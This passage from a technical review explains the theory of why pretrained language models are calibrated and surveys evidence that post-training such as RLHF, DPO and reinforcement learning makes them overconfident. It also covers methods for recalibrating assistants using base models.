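The theory allows any way of sorting replies into classes, including by meaning, as semantic confidence does. To lower the top class from 70% to 60%, the model multiplies the probability of every string in that class by 9/14, then rescales all probabilities to add up to one. "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" keep their relative probabilities, and so do the wrong answers. The loss on the full text therefore falls by the same 0.023 as in the two-outcome calculation.

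Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss. The reweighting can depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question. For example, it could lower the top class's probability wherever confidence is 70% and raise it wherever confidence is 40%.

The proof uses the slope of the average loss on all questions where the model's confidence is c and its accuracy is a. Suppose we multiply the top class's probability by eᵗ and rescale. The slope of the loss with respect to t is then c − a at t = 0. In the example the slope is 0.1, so a small negative t lowers the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero. Because the loss is convex in t, it is then at its minimum, and no such reweighting can lower it.

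Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues had already proved a version for yes-or-no outcomes in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023). Neither theorem requires the model to be close to the best possible predictor. Even a model with constant confidence can pass the test, so the theory explains calibration but does not guarantee any discrimination.

In the example, being ten points overconfident adds 0.023 to the loss, but being one point overconfident adds only about 0.0002, so training exerts little pressure to correct errors that small. Nakkiran and colleagues prove an approximate version of the theorem for this case, showing that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if reweighting could lower its loss only slightly.

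### What pretraining has to achieve

To argue that real language models pass the test, Nakkiran and colleagues need an assumption beyond the theorem. They assume that if a model could easily learn a change that lowers its loss on new text, it has already learned that change in pretraining. They find this plausible but have no full proof.

Minimizing a proper loss does not by itself guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two ranges overlap, the true probability of a positive case is 50% throughout, but the fitted curve rises steadily. Always predicting 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the sloping curve has a lower loss, and logistic regression can't bend it to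 correct the miscalibration. A neural network can, because a few extra layers are enough to compute such a correction.

The gain must also appear on new data. Guo and colleagues found poor calibration in image classifiers, which are also neural networks. Błasiok and colleagues explain that developers trained those classifiers to fit small datasets exactly, so a low training loss didn't mean a low loss on new images. Language models are trained on so much text that their training loss stays close to their loss on new text.

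*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument with a single adjustment, which multiplies every probability above a threshold by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model is miscalibrated at that threshold, some factor other than 1 lowers the loss, so a model that can learn this adjustment should have little calibration error there. Having little error at one threshold is a weaker condition than low ECE, which covers all confidence levels.

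The theory needs one more step for language models, because they write one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its reply to the question about the third president with "Jefferson" 40% of the time, "The" 50% and "Adams" 10%. Replies that begin with "The" go on to name Jefferson 60% of the time, so semantic confidence is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. To lower it to 0.6, the model has to multiply the probability of each first token by

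1 + (0.643 − 1) × g,

where g is the chance that a reply starting with that token will name Jefferson. The factors are 0.643 for "Jefferson", 0.786 for "The" and 1 for "Adams". After rescaling, the three tokens have probabilities of about 34%, 52% and 13%. If the reply starts with "The", the model must make a similar adjustment at the following tokens.

To do this, the model needs to estimate, before it has written its reply, which answers it is likely to give and how often. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has these estimates at every step, a small extra calculation is enough. The proof covers what a network could compute, not whether training would find the calculation.

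*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* finds that as a model writes more, its uncertainty per token rises above its loss on human text, so pretraining leaves some miscalibration in long texts. The paper proves that this can be corrected without increasing loss, but the proof assumes a method that can predict the uncertainty of text still to come. In both theories, correcting the current token requires forecasting the rest of the reply, which should be easier for a short answer than for a long text.

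### Why reward favours certainty

Now suppose a model faces a set of questions it can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%, and the model's beliefs match these rates. Each right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model samples answers in proportion to its beliefs, its average reward is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the model gives A with probability q, it earns 0.4 + 0.2q on average, which is highest, at 0.60, when it always gives A. After reward training, it would therefore have a semantic confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. It would become just as certain if its beliefs were 0.51 and 0.49. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest at q = 0.6 and grows without limit as q approaches 1.

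Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, without a term that encourages variety, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. This is slightly too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. An optimal policy could spread its probability over several wordings of the right answer, though if only one meaning is right, it would still put all its probability on that meaning.

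Certainty is justified when the model has learned the answer to a question. According to Ma and colleagues, overconfidence arises on new questions. The model's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions, but the right answer can change abruptly, so certainty learned on the training questions can carry over to questions the model gets wrong.

A reward that depends on both the answer and the model's stated confidence can avoid this. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes both. One suitable penalty is the squared error used in the Brier score. For answers that are right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.40 at a confidence of 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.24 at 0.6. Such a reward calibrates the stated confidence, but the probabilities of the answers themselves can still become extreme.

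Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. An overconfident model lowers its confidence by making its high-confidence responses less likely, but those responses are also more often correct. Their calculation, however, treats accuracy as a fixed target in the calibration term. Raising an overconfident model's accuracy also narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so the real conflict may be smaller.

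*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the same distinction between training methods with a simpler argument. Minimizing log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which brings the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning instead gives more probability to outputs that receive more reward than average, and repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. The likelihood argument assumes that the model comes close to the data's true probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues assume only that the model has no easy way left to reduce its loss, which can be true even when its probabilities are far from the true ones. They also argue that likelihood training alone should not be expected to calibrate a model when it uses chain-of-thought reasoning.

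The two accounts agree about direct preference optimization (DPO), which is an awkward case because it also maximizes a likelihood. As Xie and colleagues point out, it is the likelihood of people's preferences between two responses. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time. With β as the setting that scales the comparison, the DPO loss is lowest when

β × ln(change in the odds of A over B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

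At β = 0.1, the model must multiply the odds of A over B by about 58. It then correctly predicts the 60% preference for A, but its own probabilities are far more lopsided than people's opinions. DPO's loss is proper for the predicted preference, not for the model's own probabilities. The experiments in *Know When You're Wrong* are less clear-cut than its theory, since further reinforcement learning and DPO slightly lowered ECE in a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

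### When post-training acts like a lower temperature

With the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, the objective for one prompt is to choose the probabilities π(y) of the responses y that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference probabilities π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response, where r(y) is the reward, and so

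π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula holds for RLHF and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which differ here only in where the reward comes from.

If the reference model's probabilities match the example's average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, training would raise the probability of answer A from 60% to 65% at β = 1 and to 92% at β = 0.1. The KL penalty limits the push towards certainty but doesn't remove it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in reinforcement learning generally, this push comes from maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only opposes it.

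In one special case the result is very simple. Suppose the reward for a response rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its reference probability:

r(y) = k ln π_ref(y) + b, with k above zero.

The constant b cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, which leaves

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + k/β).

This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1 / (1 + k/β), so a temperature of 1 + k/β reverses it exactly. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the case k = 1, in which the reward is the reference log-probability. In that case, with β = 0.5, the power is 3, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.77 and 0.23, and a temperature of 3 restores the original values.

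A reward could roughly follow this pattern if the reference model already tends to give good answers higher probability. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls training a model towards its own most certain responses "sharpening", and argues from earlier successes that this certainty often goes with quality. Kadavath and colleagues found some direct support in a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF. The model looked very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks. In the simple case, that temperature would correspond to training that had turned 60% into 73%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

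The formula shows several ways this could happen. The reward may depend on something unrelated to the reference probability, such as a confident tone. If it ranks a less likely response above a more likely one, no temperature can restore the original order. The slope k may also vary between questions, so each needs its own temperature. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token because the size of the shift after RLHF varies. Their method improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier correction methods on three benchmarks.

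A reward for correctness isn't exactly linear in the log of an answer's probability, even if the reference model is perfectly calibrated. An answer with probability p is then right with probability p, so its average reward is p. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the reward, while doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4. Training would therefore sharpen the probabilities of already likely answers more than a single lower temperature would.

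If the model can tell the questions apart, a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor relative to the wrong ones. With a very small β, the ideal result is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network often can't represent that result, and that training then drifts towards putting nearly all the probability on a few valid responses. Raising the temperature wouldn't reliably recover the lost variety.

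Length causes a further problem, because temperature normally acts on one token at a time while the formula applies to whole responses. Suppose a response starts with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. A has one possible continuation, and B has four equally likely ones. Squaring the whole-response probabilities gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a total weight of 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625, so A's probability rises to 80%. Applying a temperature of 2 to each token would lower it only to 67%, not to the original 50%. Tomihari and Sato prove that the mismatch depends on how varied the continuations are after each token. Single-token answers, such as option letters, don't have this problem, so a temperature that corrects multiple-choice probabilities may not correct semantic confidence in longer answers.

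### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues derive three predictions. Base models that answer directly should have calibrated semantic confidence. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or verifiable rewards need not be calibrated, because these methods don't minimize log loss on text. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, should also break the guarantee of calibration, even in a base model. On a hard maths problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the working.

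They tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations, adding instruction-tuned chat models and chain-of-thought prompts to the tests of base models described earlier. They used chain-of-thought only for the two maths datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems).

| Model | Way of answering | Calibration expected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
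| Base | Chain-of-thought | No | Underconfident on both maths datasets |
| Instruct | Phrase or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruct | Chain-of-thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The results for base models that answer directly are the strongest support for the theory, because it predicts that these models will be calibrated and the results could have shown otherwise. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration for the other groups, but it doesn't rule it out, so a well-calibrated chat model wouldn't refute it. The overconfidence of many chat models follows from the argument about reward rather than from the theorem. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had made versions of all three predictions. In one family of models with published intermediate stages, the instruction-tuned version stayed better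 calibrated than the DPO version, as the theory would suggest.

Base models that reason are underconfident partly because semantic confidence is the share of sampled solutions that reach the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the same answer and the other 20 are scattered over many others. The most common answer then has a confidence of 0.6. If answers with that much support are almost always right, the model is underconfident by about 40 percentage points. The same 0.6 is accurate for a single attempt, because a user who draws one of the 50 solutions at random would get the right answer only about 60% of the time.

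### Can a model learn its own answers?

The theory's more distinctive claim is that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K using five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they tried all three ways of answering.

For each question, they sampled 50 replies and reduced each to its final answer. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, to produce those final answers directly. For chain-of-thought replies, the adapter had to predict the answer the reasoning would have reached without writing the reasoning out. The training resembles that for P(IK) but needs no answer key, because the target is the model's own answer, right or wrong.

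The score was the adapter's log loss on 2,000 questions held out from training, minus the entropy of the model's own answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. A score near zero means the adapter has learned how often the model gives each answer.

Among the 15 combinations of model and answering style, those with a low score also had low calibration error. The chain-of-thought combinations and the 0.5B model answering in full sentences were high on both. The correlation could largely reflect the difference between reasoning and direct answers, which had other possible causes. The 0.5B case is more informative because the model had trouble predicting its own answers and was poorly calibrated, as the theory predicts, even though it didn't reason before answering. But it is a single case from one model family and one dataset. A stronger test would vary how predictable a model's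 answers are while keeping the answering style fixed.

### Where the theory does not apply

The theory covers only semantic confidence. Training with log loss pushes a model to name Jefferson in 70% of its samples if that answer is right 70% of the time. It doesn't push the model to write "70%" next to the answer unless the training text contains many stated confidences that match how often the writers were right. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of training also calibrate stated confidence.

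The guarantee also holds only for questions that resemble the training text. To be calibrated on trivia and maths separately, a model must be able to tell the two apart. Otherwise, it could be overconfident on one and underconfident on the other but still calibrated on average. A model can easily distinguish datasets as different as those in the tests, but may have more trouble distinguishing, for example, easy and hard questions on the same subject.

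Common misconceptions are a more serious exception, because log loss calibrates a model to what people write. If 80% of the text that answers some question repeats a myth, a model that has learned the text well will give the myth a probability of 80%, even though it is false. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they would not be surprised to find base models miscalibrated on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on that dataset, which the theory allows but doesn't explain.

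## Released models measured before and after post-training

Under the theory, a post-trained model can be well or badly calibrated, so its calibration has to be measured. The simplest way is to give the same questions to a base model and to the assistant its developer made from it. Most researchers who have done this used lettered multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answer probabilities.

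### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration by setting its temperature to 2.5. Anthropic had trained the model, a helpful and harmless assistant, from the base models in the same study. In a two-way choice, that temperature lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%. The same value worked on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities by a similar amount on all three. Kadavath and colleagues also point to earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. They tried only one training recipe, and they tested calibration but not discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

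OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of calibration plots on a subset of MMLU. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was clearly worse afterwards. Lower accuracy is unlikely to be the reason, because the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave to both.

The ECE values usually quoted for the two plots are 0.007 and 0.074. They look small partly because the plots count the probability of all four options, not only the chosen one. Suppose a model is certain of every answer and has accuracy a. A quarter of its predictions are at 1, with a gap of 1 − a. The other three quarters are at 0, with a gap of (1 − a)/3. Its ECE is therefore

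¼ × (1 − a) + ¾ × (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2,

which is half of what it would be for the chosen answers alone. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the whole of MMLU, where complete certainty would give an ECE of only 0.068. If the subset was about as hard as the whole, the post-trained model was roughly as miscalibrated as a model that is certain of every answer.

Cole and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version Google had instruction-tuned but not trained on preferences. They tested both models on the unambiguous part of Natural Questions and on AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. The last column again gives the share of questions a system could answer with 80% accuracy when repetition is used to choose which ones it answers.

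| Dataset and model | Accuracy | ECE, likelihood | ECE, repetition | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, repetition | Answerable at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, PaLM | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.843 | 0.830 | 45.4% |
| Natural Questions, Flan-PaLM | 65.8% | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.833 | 0.797 | 71.2% |
| AmbigQA, PaLM | 44.8% | 0.316 | 0.120 | 0.731 | 0.821 | 26.2% |
| AmbigQA, Flan-PaLM | 57.6% | 0.356 | 0.137 | 0.698 | 0.794 | 52.9% |

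In Cole and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning raised accuracy but made likelihood worse for ranking on both datasets. They write that it made likelihood worse for calibration too, but that happened only on AmbigQA. On Natural Questions, the ECE of likelihood fell by almost a third. The AmbigQA figure is hard to interpret because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Some AmbigQA replies restate the question before answering it, and Cole and colleagues note that the extra length makes likelihood less useful.

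Switching from likelihood to sampling repetition helped most on AmbigQA, where it cut Flan-PaLM's ECE from 0.356 to 0.137 and raised its AUROC by almost 0.1. But repetition was slightly worse in Flan-PaLM than in PaLM on every measure of calibration and ranking, and on Natural Questions it had become worse than likelihood.

The losses in AUROC were small, between 0.01 and 0.033, and the gain in accuracy far outweighed them for someone using the system. At 80% accuracy, Flan-PaLM could answer twice as many AmbigQA questions as PaLM.

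### Six model pairs on MMLU

A more recent study covers more models and separates two changes that the earlier ones had combined. Post-training changes a model's parameters, but it also comes with a chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier researchers had tested post-trained models only inside that format, so the format itself might have caused the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models in three conditions:

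- the base model with a plain prompt that ends in "Answer:";
- the post-trained model with the same plain prompt;
- the post-trained model with the chat template, where the question is the user's message and the assistant's reply begins with "Answer:".

Starting the reply this way stops the model from opening with a word such as "Sure", so the next token should be an option letter in all three conditions. The wording of the instruction differs slightly between the plain and chat prompts, so the third condition doesn't perfectly isolate the template's effect.

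On average, ECE rose by 13.1 points from the first condition to the second, which changed the parameters, and by another 2.7 points from the second to the third, which added the template. Most of the harm to calibration therefore comes from the changed parameters. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points and then 1.1, which would normally improve the Brier score, but the score got worse by 0.065 and then 0.015.

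Results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. The last three columns below are not in the paper but can be calculated from its accuracies and errors. The certainty ceiling is the ECE of a model that gives 100% confidence to every answer, which equals 1 minus accuracy in the third condition.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat template | Total rise | Certainty ceiling | Final ECE as share of ceiling |
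|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 96% |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE that counts all four options, but their values are too high for that. By the calculation above, Gemma 3 4B would have an all-option ECE of only 0.21 if it were completely certain of every answer. The values fit an ECE for the chosen answer, which would equal 1 − accuracy for a completely certain model. A model can slightly exceed 1 − accuracy, as Gemma 3 4B does, if it is underconfident in some bins.

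In every family, the larger model's ECE rose by at most about half as much as the smaller one's. Nearly all of this advantage appears to come from the larger models being right more often, which lowers their ceiling, rather than from keeping more of their self-knowledge through post-training. If each larger model had reached the same share of its ceiling as the smaller model in its family, its ECE would have been about 0.11 for Llama, 0.15 for Qwen and 0.26 for Gemma. The measured values are 0.11, 0.14 and 0.25.

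Mean confidence supports the same conclusion. When a model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is about 97% for both Qwen models, 99% or more for both Gemma models, 86% for Llama 8B and 90% for Llama 70B. The larger models were therefore about as confident as the smaller ones, or more so.

Model family matters much more than size. After post-training, both Llama models were at about half their ceiling, while both Gemma models assigned close to full confidence to every answer. The developers' different post-training recipes are the obvious candidate explanation, but the families also differ in pretraining.

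The smaller differences could be sampling error. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.04 or 0.05 by chance, so most of the base models are about as well calibrated as the test can detect. The rises for Qwen and Gemma are far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 89% and 82% of the ceiling could easily be due to chance.

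Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that calibration was worse after post-training when they asked models to state or judge their confidence, and that models were more confident in answers presented as their own. They did not measure AUROC, so their results don't show whether post-training makes a model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Other ways of scoring the options

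Not every measurement shows harm from post-training. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared base and post-trained versions of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. They tested the models on questions from five benchmarks without giving them solved examples.

They measure confidence in three ways. The first scores each option as a continuation of the question by summing the scores of its tokens. The second uses only the score of the option's lowest-scoring token. They introduced it because options often share most of their text, as with four masses in kilograms that differ only in the exponent. The third uses the probability the model gives to the option's letter as the answer.

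With the first method, ECE fell after post-training in some cases, including OLMo-7B on HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible sentence endings) and Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. Oh and Hwang also measured static calibration error (SCE), which accounts for the confidence in every option. In the same cases, SCE rose or hardly changed. With the second method, it fell by 1% to 6% for two models on two tasks. With option letters, it rose for every model on every task.

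Oh and Hwang conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration under strict enough conditions. This conclusion is weakened because they settled on SCE after seeing that it rose consistently, so the consistency of the later results is partly a product of that choice. They also report percentage changes, which can look large when the base model's error is tiny. But there is good reason to prefer option letters to option texts, which overlap, and the result agrees with that of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues on newer models. The exceptions are a reason to doubt that post-training ruins calibration on every measure, but they are not evidence that it leaves answer probabilities unchanged.

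Oh and Hwang also ranked the models by how much SCE rose with option letters. The order was almost the same on every task, with OLMo-7B always changing most and Qwen2-72B least. Because the models have similar architectures, Oh and Hwang attribute the differences in SCE increase to the data and algorithms used in post-training.

### Miscalibrated probabilities can still rank answers

Even a badly overconfident model might give its right answers slightly higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested this on 14 chat models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024). They used five multiple-choice datasets and two prompt wordings, and measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave the answer letter it chose.

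Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but AUROC was significantly better than chance for the ten most accurate models in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and wording. The same was true of the other four models in only half of their combinations. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average AUROC, 0.855. Falcon 7B, whose answers were barely more accurate than guessing, had the lowest, 0.518.

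Across the 14 models, average AUROC correlated strongly with average accuracy (0.83), but calibration error had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues infer that, with current post-training methods, models will get better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct as they improve, but their calibration will not get better.

The second half of that inference is less certain than the first. With 14 models, a measured correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.67 and 0.36. Calibration error might well fall as accuracy rises, as it does within each family that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, but differences between post-training recipes might be hiding the trend. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in AUROC. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of questions correctly, but their AUROCs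 were 0.60 and 0.76.

Plaut and colleagues also showed that the ranking can be used to decide when a model should decline to answer. They gave a model one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and minus one or minus two points for a wrong answer. They used just 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which the model should decline, and scores improved substantially. A threshold requires only a good ranking, so it works even if answers given 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time.

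Plaut and colleagues conclude from these results and those of Kadavath and colleagues that post-training distorts a model's information about its own uncertainty but does not erase it. An AUROC well above 0.5 rules out complete erasure, but it doesn't show how much information was lost, because Plaut and colleagues tested no base models. The loss was small in the Flan-PaLM comparison, which does include the base model, but that comparison covers only one model and only instruction tuning.

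### Recalibrating an assistant from its base model

If the base model is well calibrated, it could serve as a reference for correcting the assistant's confidence without labeled answers. Two recent methods do this, and their success helps show what kind of damage post-training does to calibration.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the simpler method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). The method uses the temperature that brings the assistant's option probabilities closest to the base model's. For example, if the base model gives "True" a probability of 0.7 and the assistant gives it 0.95, a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the assistant's probability to 0.7.

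Matching the two models is difficult when they disagree. If the base model gives "True" a probability of 0.7 but the assistant gives "False" 0.95, a perfect match would require lowering the assistant's probability for "False" to 0.3. No temperature can lower it below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes the two options equally likely. The base model's 0.3 is probably also too low for the assistant's answer, since assistants are usually more accurate than their base models. Including such questions when fitting the temperature pushes it too high and makes the assistant underconfident.

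Luo and colleagues state that, for any number of options k, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the assistant's choice a probability below 1/k. This isn't always true for more than two options, because a finite temperature can fit better if both models rate the same two options far above the rest but in opposite order. Still, when they fitted the temperature only to questions on which the models disagreed, it rose to very high values. DACA therefore uses only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.

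On MMLU, this cut ECE from 0.237 to 0.086 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.129 to 0.078 for Llama 3 70B. Ordinary temperature scaling, which needs the right answers, gave 0.097 and 0.084. It probably did no better because each MMLU subject had few labelled questions for fitting the temperature.

DACA's strong results are a little surprising. When two models agree, their answer is more likely to be right, so the base model's confidence may be too low on the questions DACA uses to set its temperature. DACA then applies that temperature to questions where the models disagree, and the assistant's answers there are probably less reliable. These two errors have opposite effects and may partly cancel.

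The reference doesn't have to be the assistant's own base model. OpenAI has not released one for GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 12B, and GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Using two other small base models as references worked nearly as well. DACA's success shows that much of the miscalibration on multiple-choice questions is in the overall scale of the confidences, since adjusting them with a single number per dataset or subject removes most of it. It isn't evidence that an assistant's base model contains special information about the assistant.

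*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to answers in the model's own words. The assistant answers the question, then the base model reads both and assigns a probability to each token of the answer. The average of those probabilities is the confidence. Across five datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this method reduced average ECE from 0.370 to 0.164.

The results varied greatly by dataset. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions, it fell only from 0.453 to 0.246, and on three of the five datasets every model still had an ECE of at least 0.15. Averaging token probabilities may partly explain the remaining error, because predictable tokens can raise the average for a doubtful answer. If the base model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.5 and then "Jefferson" 0.98, the average is 0.74, but the probability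 of the full name is only 0.49.

On TriviaQA, the assistants' own probabilities, once rescaled with a temperature fitted on labels, had about the same Brier scores as the base models' probabilities for the same answers. This suggests that on TriviaQA the base model mainly contributes a better scale, rather than information that the assistant has lost.

| Assistant, on TriviaQA | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, labelled temperature | Brier, base model's probabilities |
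|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.312 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.195 |

On this dataset, the assistants seem to have kept nearly all the useful information. The evidence for this is weaker on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, both methods brought ECE below 0.04, but the Brier score was 0.202 with the labelled temperature and 0.147 with the base model's probabilities, so the base model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. DACA, which also applies only a temperature, had a Brier score of 0.180 for the same assistant, so part of the difference may come from how each method measured the assistant's confidence.

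Running a second model for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the base model's probabilities from the assistant's final hidden state. This is the long list of numbers from which a network's last layer computes the logits at each token. They trained a linear map (a matrix plus an offset) to turn the assistant's hidden state into the one the base model would have had for the same text, then passed the result through the base model's last layer. They needed questions to train the map, but didn't need the correct answers.

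The linear map gave an average ECE of 0.186, close to the 0.164 from running the base model. On datasets it had not trained on, its ECE was no worse on average, while the ECE of labelled temperature scaling rose by 0.089. Unlike the linear map, a temperature fitted to one dataset depends on the model's accuracy on that dataset.

Tan and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves the calibration information recoverable by a simple transformation. Their results support this, although the transformation uses a matrix with millions of entries, which is much less simple than adjusting a single temperature. A hidden state can also contain information that the assistant's output probabilities no longer express, so the result is stronger evidence about what a developer could recover than about the probabilities a user receives.

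### Which training step does the damage?

Most of these assistants went through several training stages, so the comparisons don't show which stage caused the decline. Flan-PaLM is an exception. Its post-training consisted of instruction tuning, so its results show that this stage alone can make a model slightly worse at ranking its answers. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training method in any detail, and Cole and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 plots don't separate instruction tuning from reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute their 13.1 points to "instruction tuning", but they use that term for all post-training.

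Models released at several stages of training let researchers compare the effects of individual stages. Luo and colleagues used the medical exam questions to test versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the research institute Ai2 had post-trained. Tan and colleagues used TriviaQA to test stages of OLMo 2 7B.

| Last stage completed | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE after DACA | Llama 3.1 8B, Brier after DACA | OLMo 2 7B, ECE |
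|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.213 | 0.163 |
| DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.212 | 0.196 |
| RL with verifiable rewards | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

In the Llama models, ECE was 0.149 after instruction tuning, rose by another 0.10 with DPO and then hardly changed. The Brier scores after recalibration are almost identical, which suggests that DPO further distorted the scale of the models' confidence but lost little or no information. In OLMo 2, DPO added only 0.03 to ECE, and reinforcement learning added half as much again.

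These differences don't isolate the effect of each method, because every stage started from the model the previous one produced and used different data. Reinforcement learning may have added almost nothing to the Llama models because DPO had already made them very confident, and it might have done much more if it had come first. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to start from the same checkpoint and change only the training method.

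## Training experiments that isolate the cause and test repairs

Several teams have trained models, or compared checkpoints from one training run, to find out which step damages self-assessment. They blame different steps, partly because some trained their models much more than others and partly because they measured different kinds of confidence. Some also tried to repair the damage, which gives evidence on whether post-training destroys a model's information about its own errors or only distorts how the model expresses it.

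### Instruction tuning on synthetic and human data

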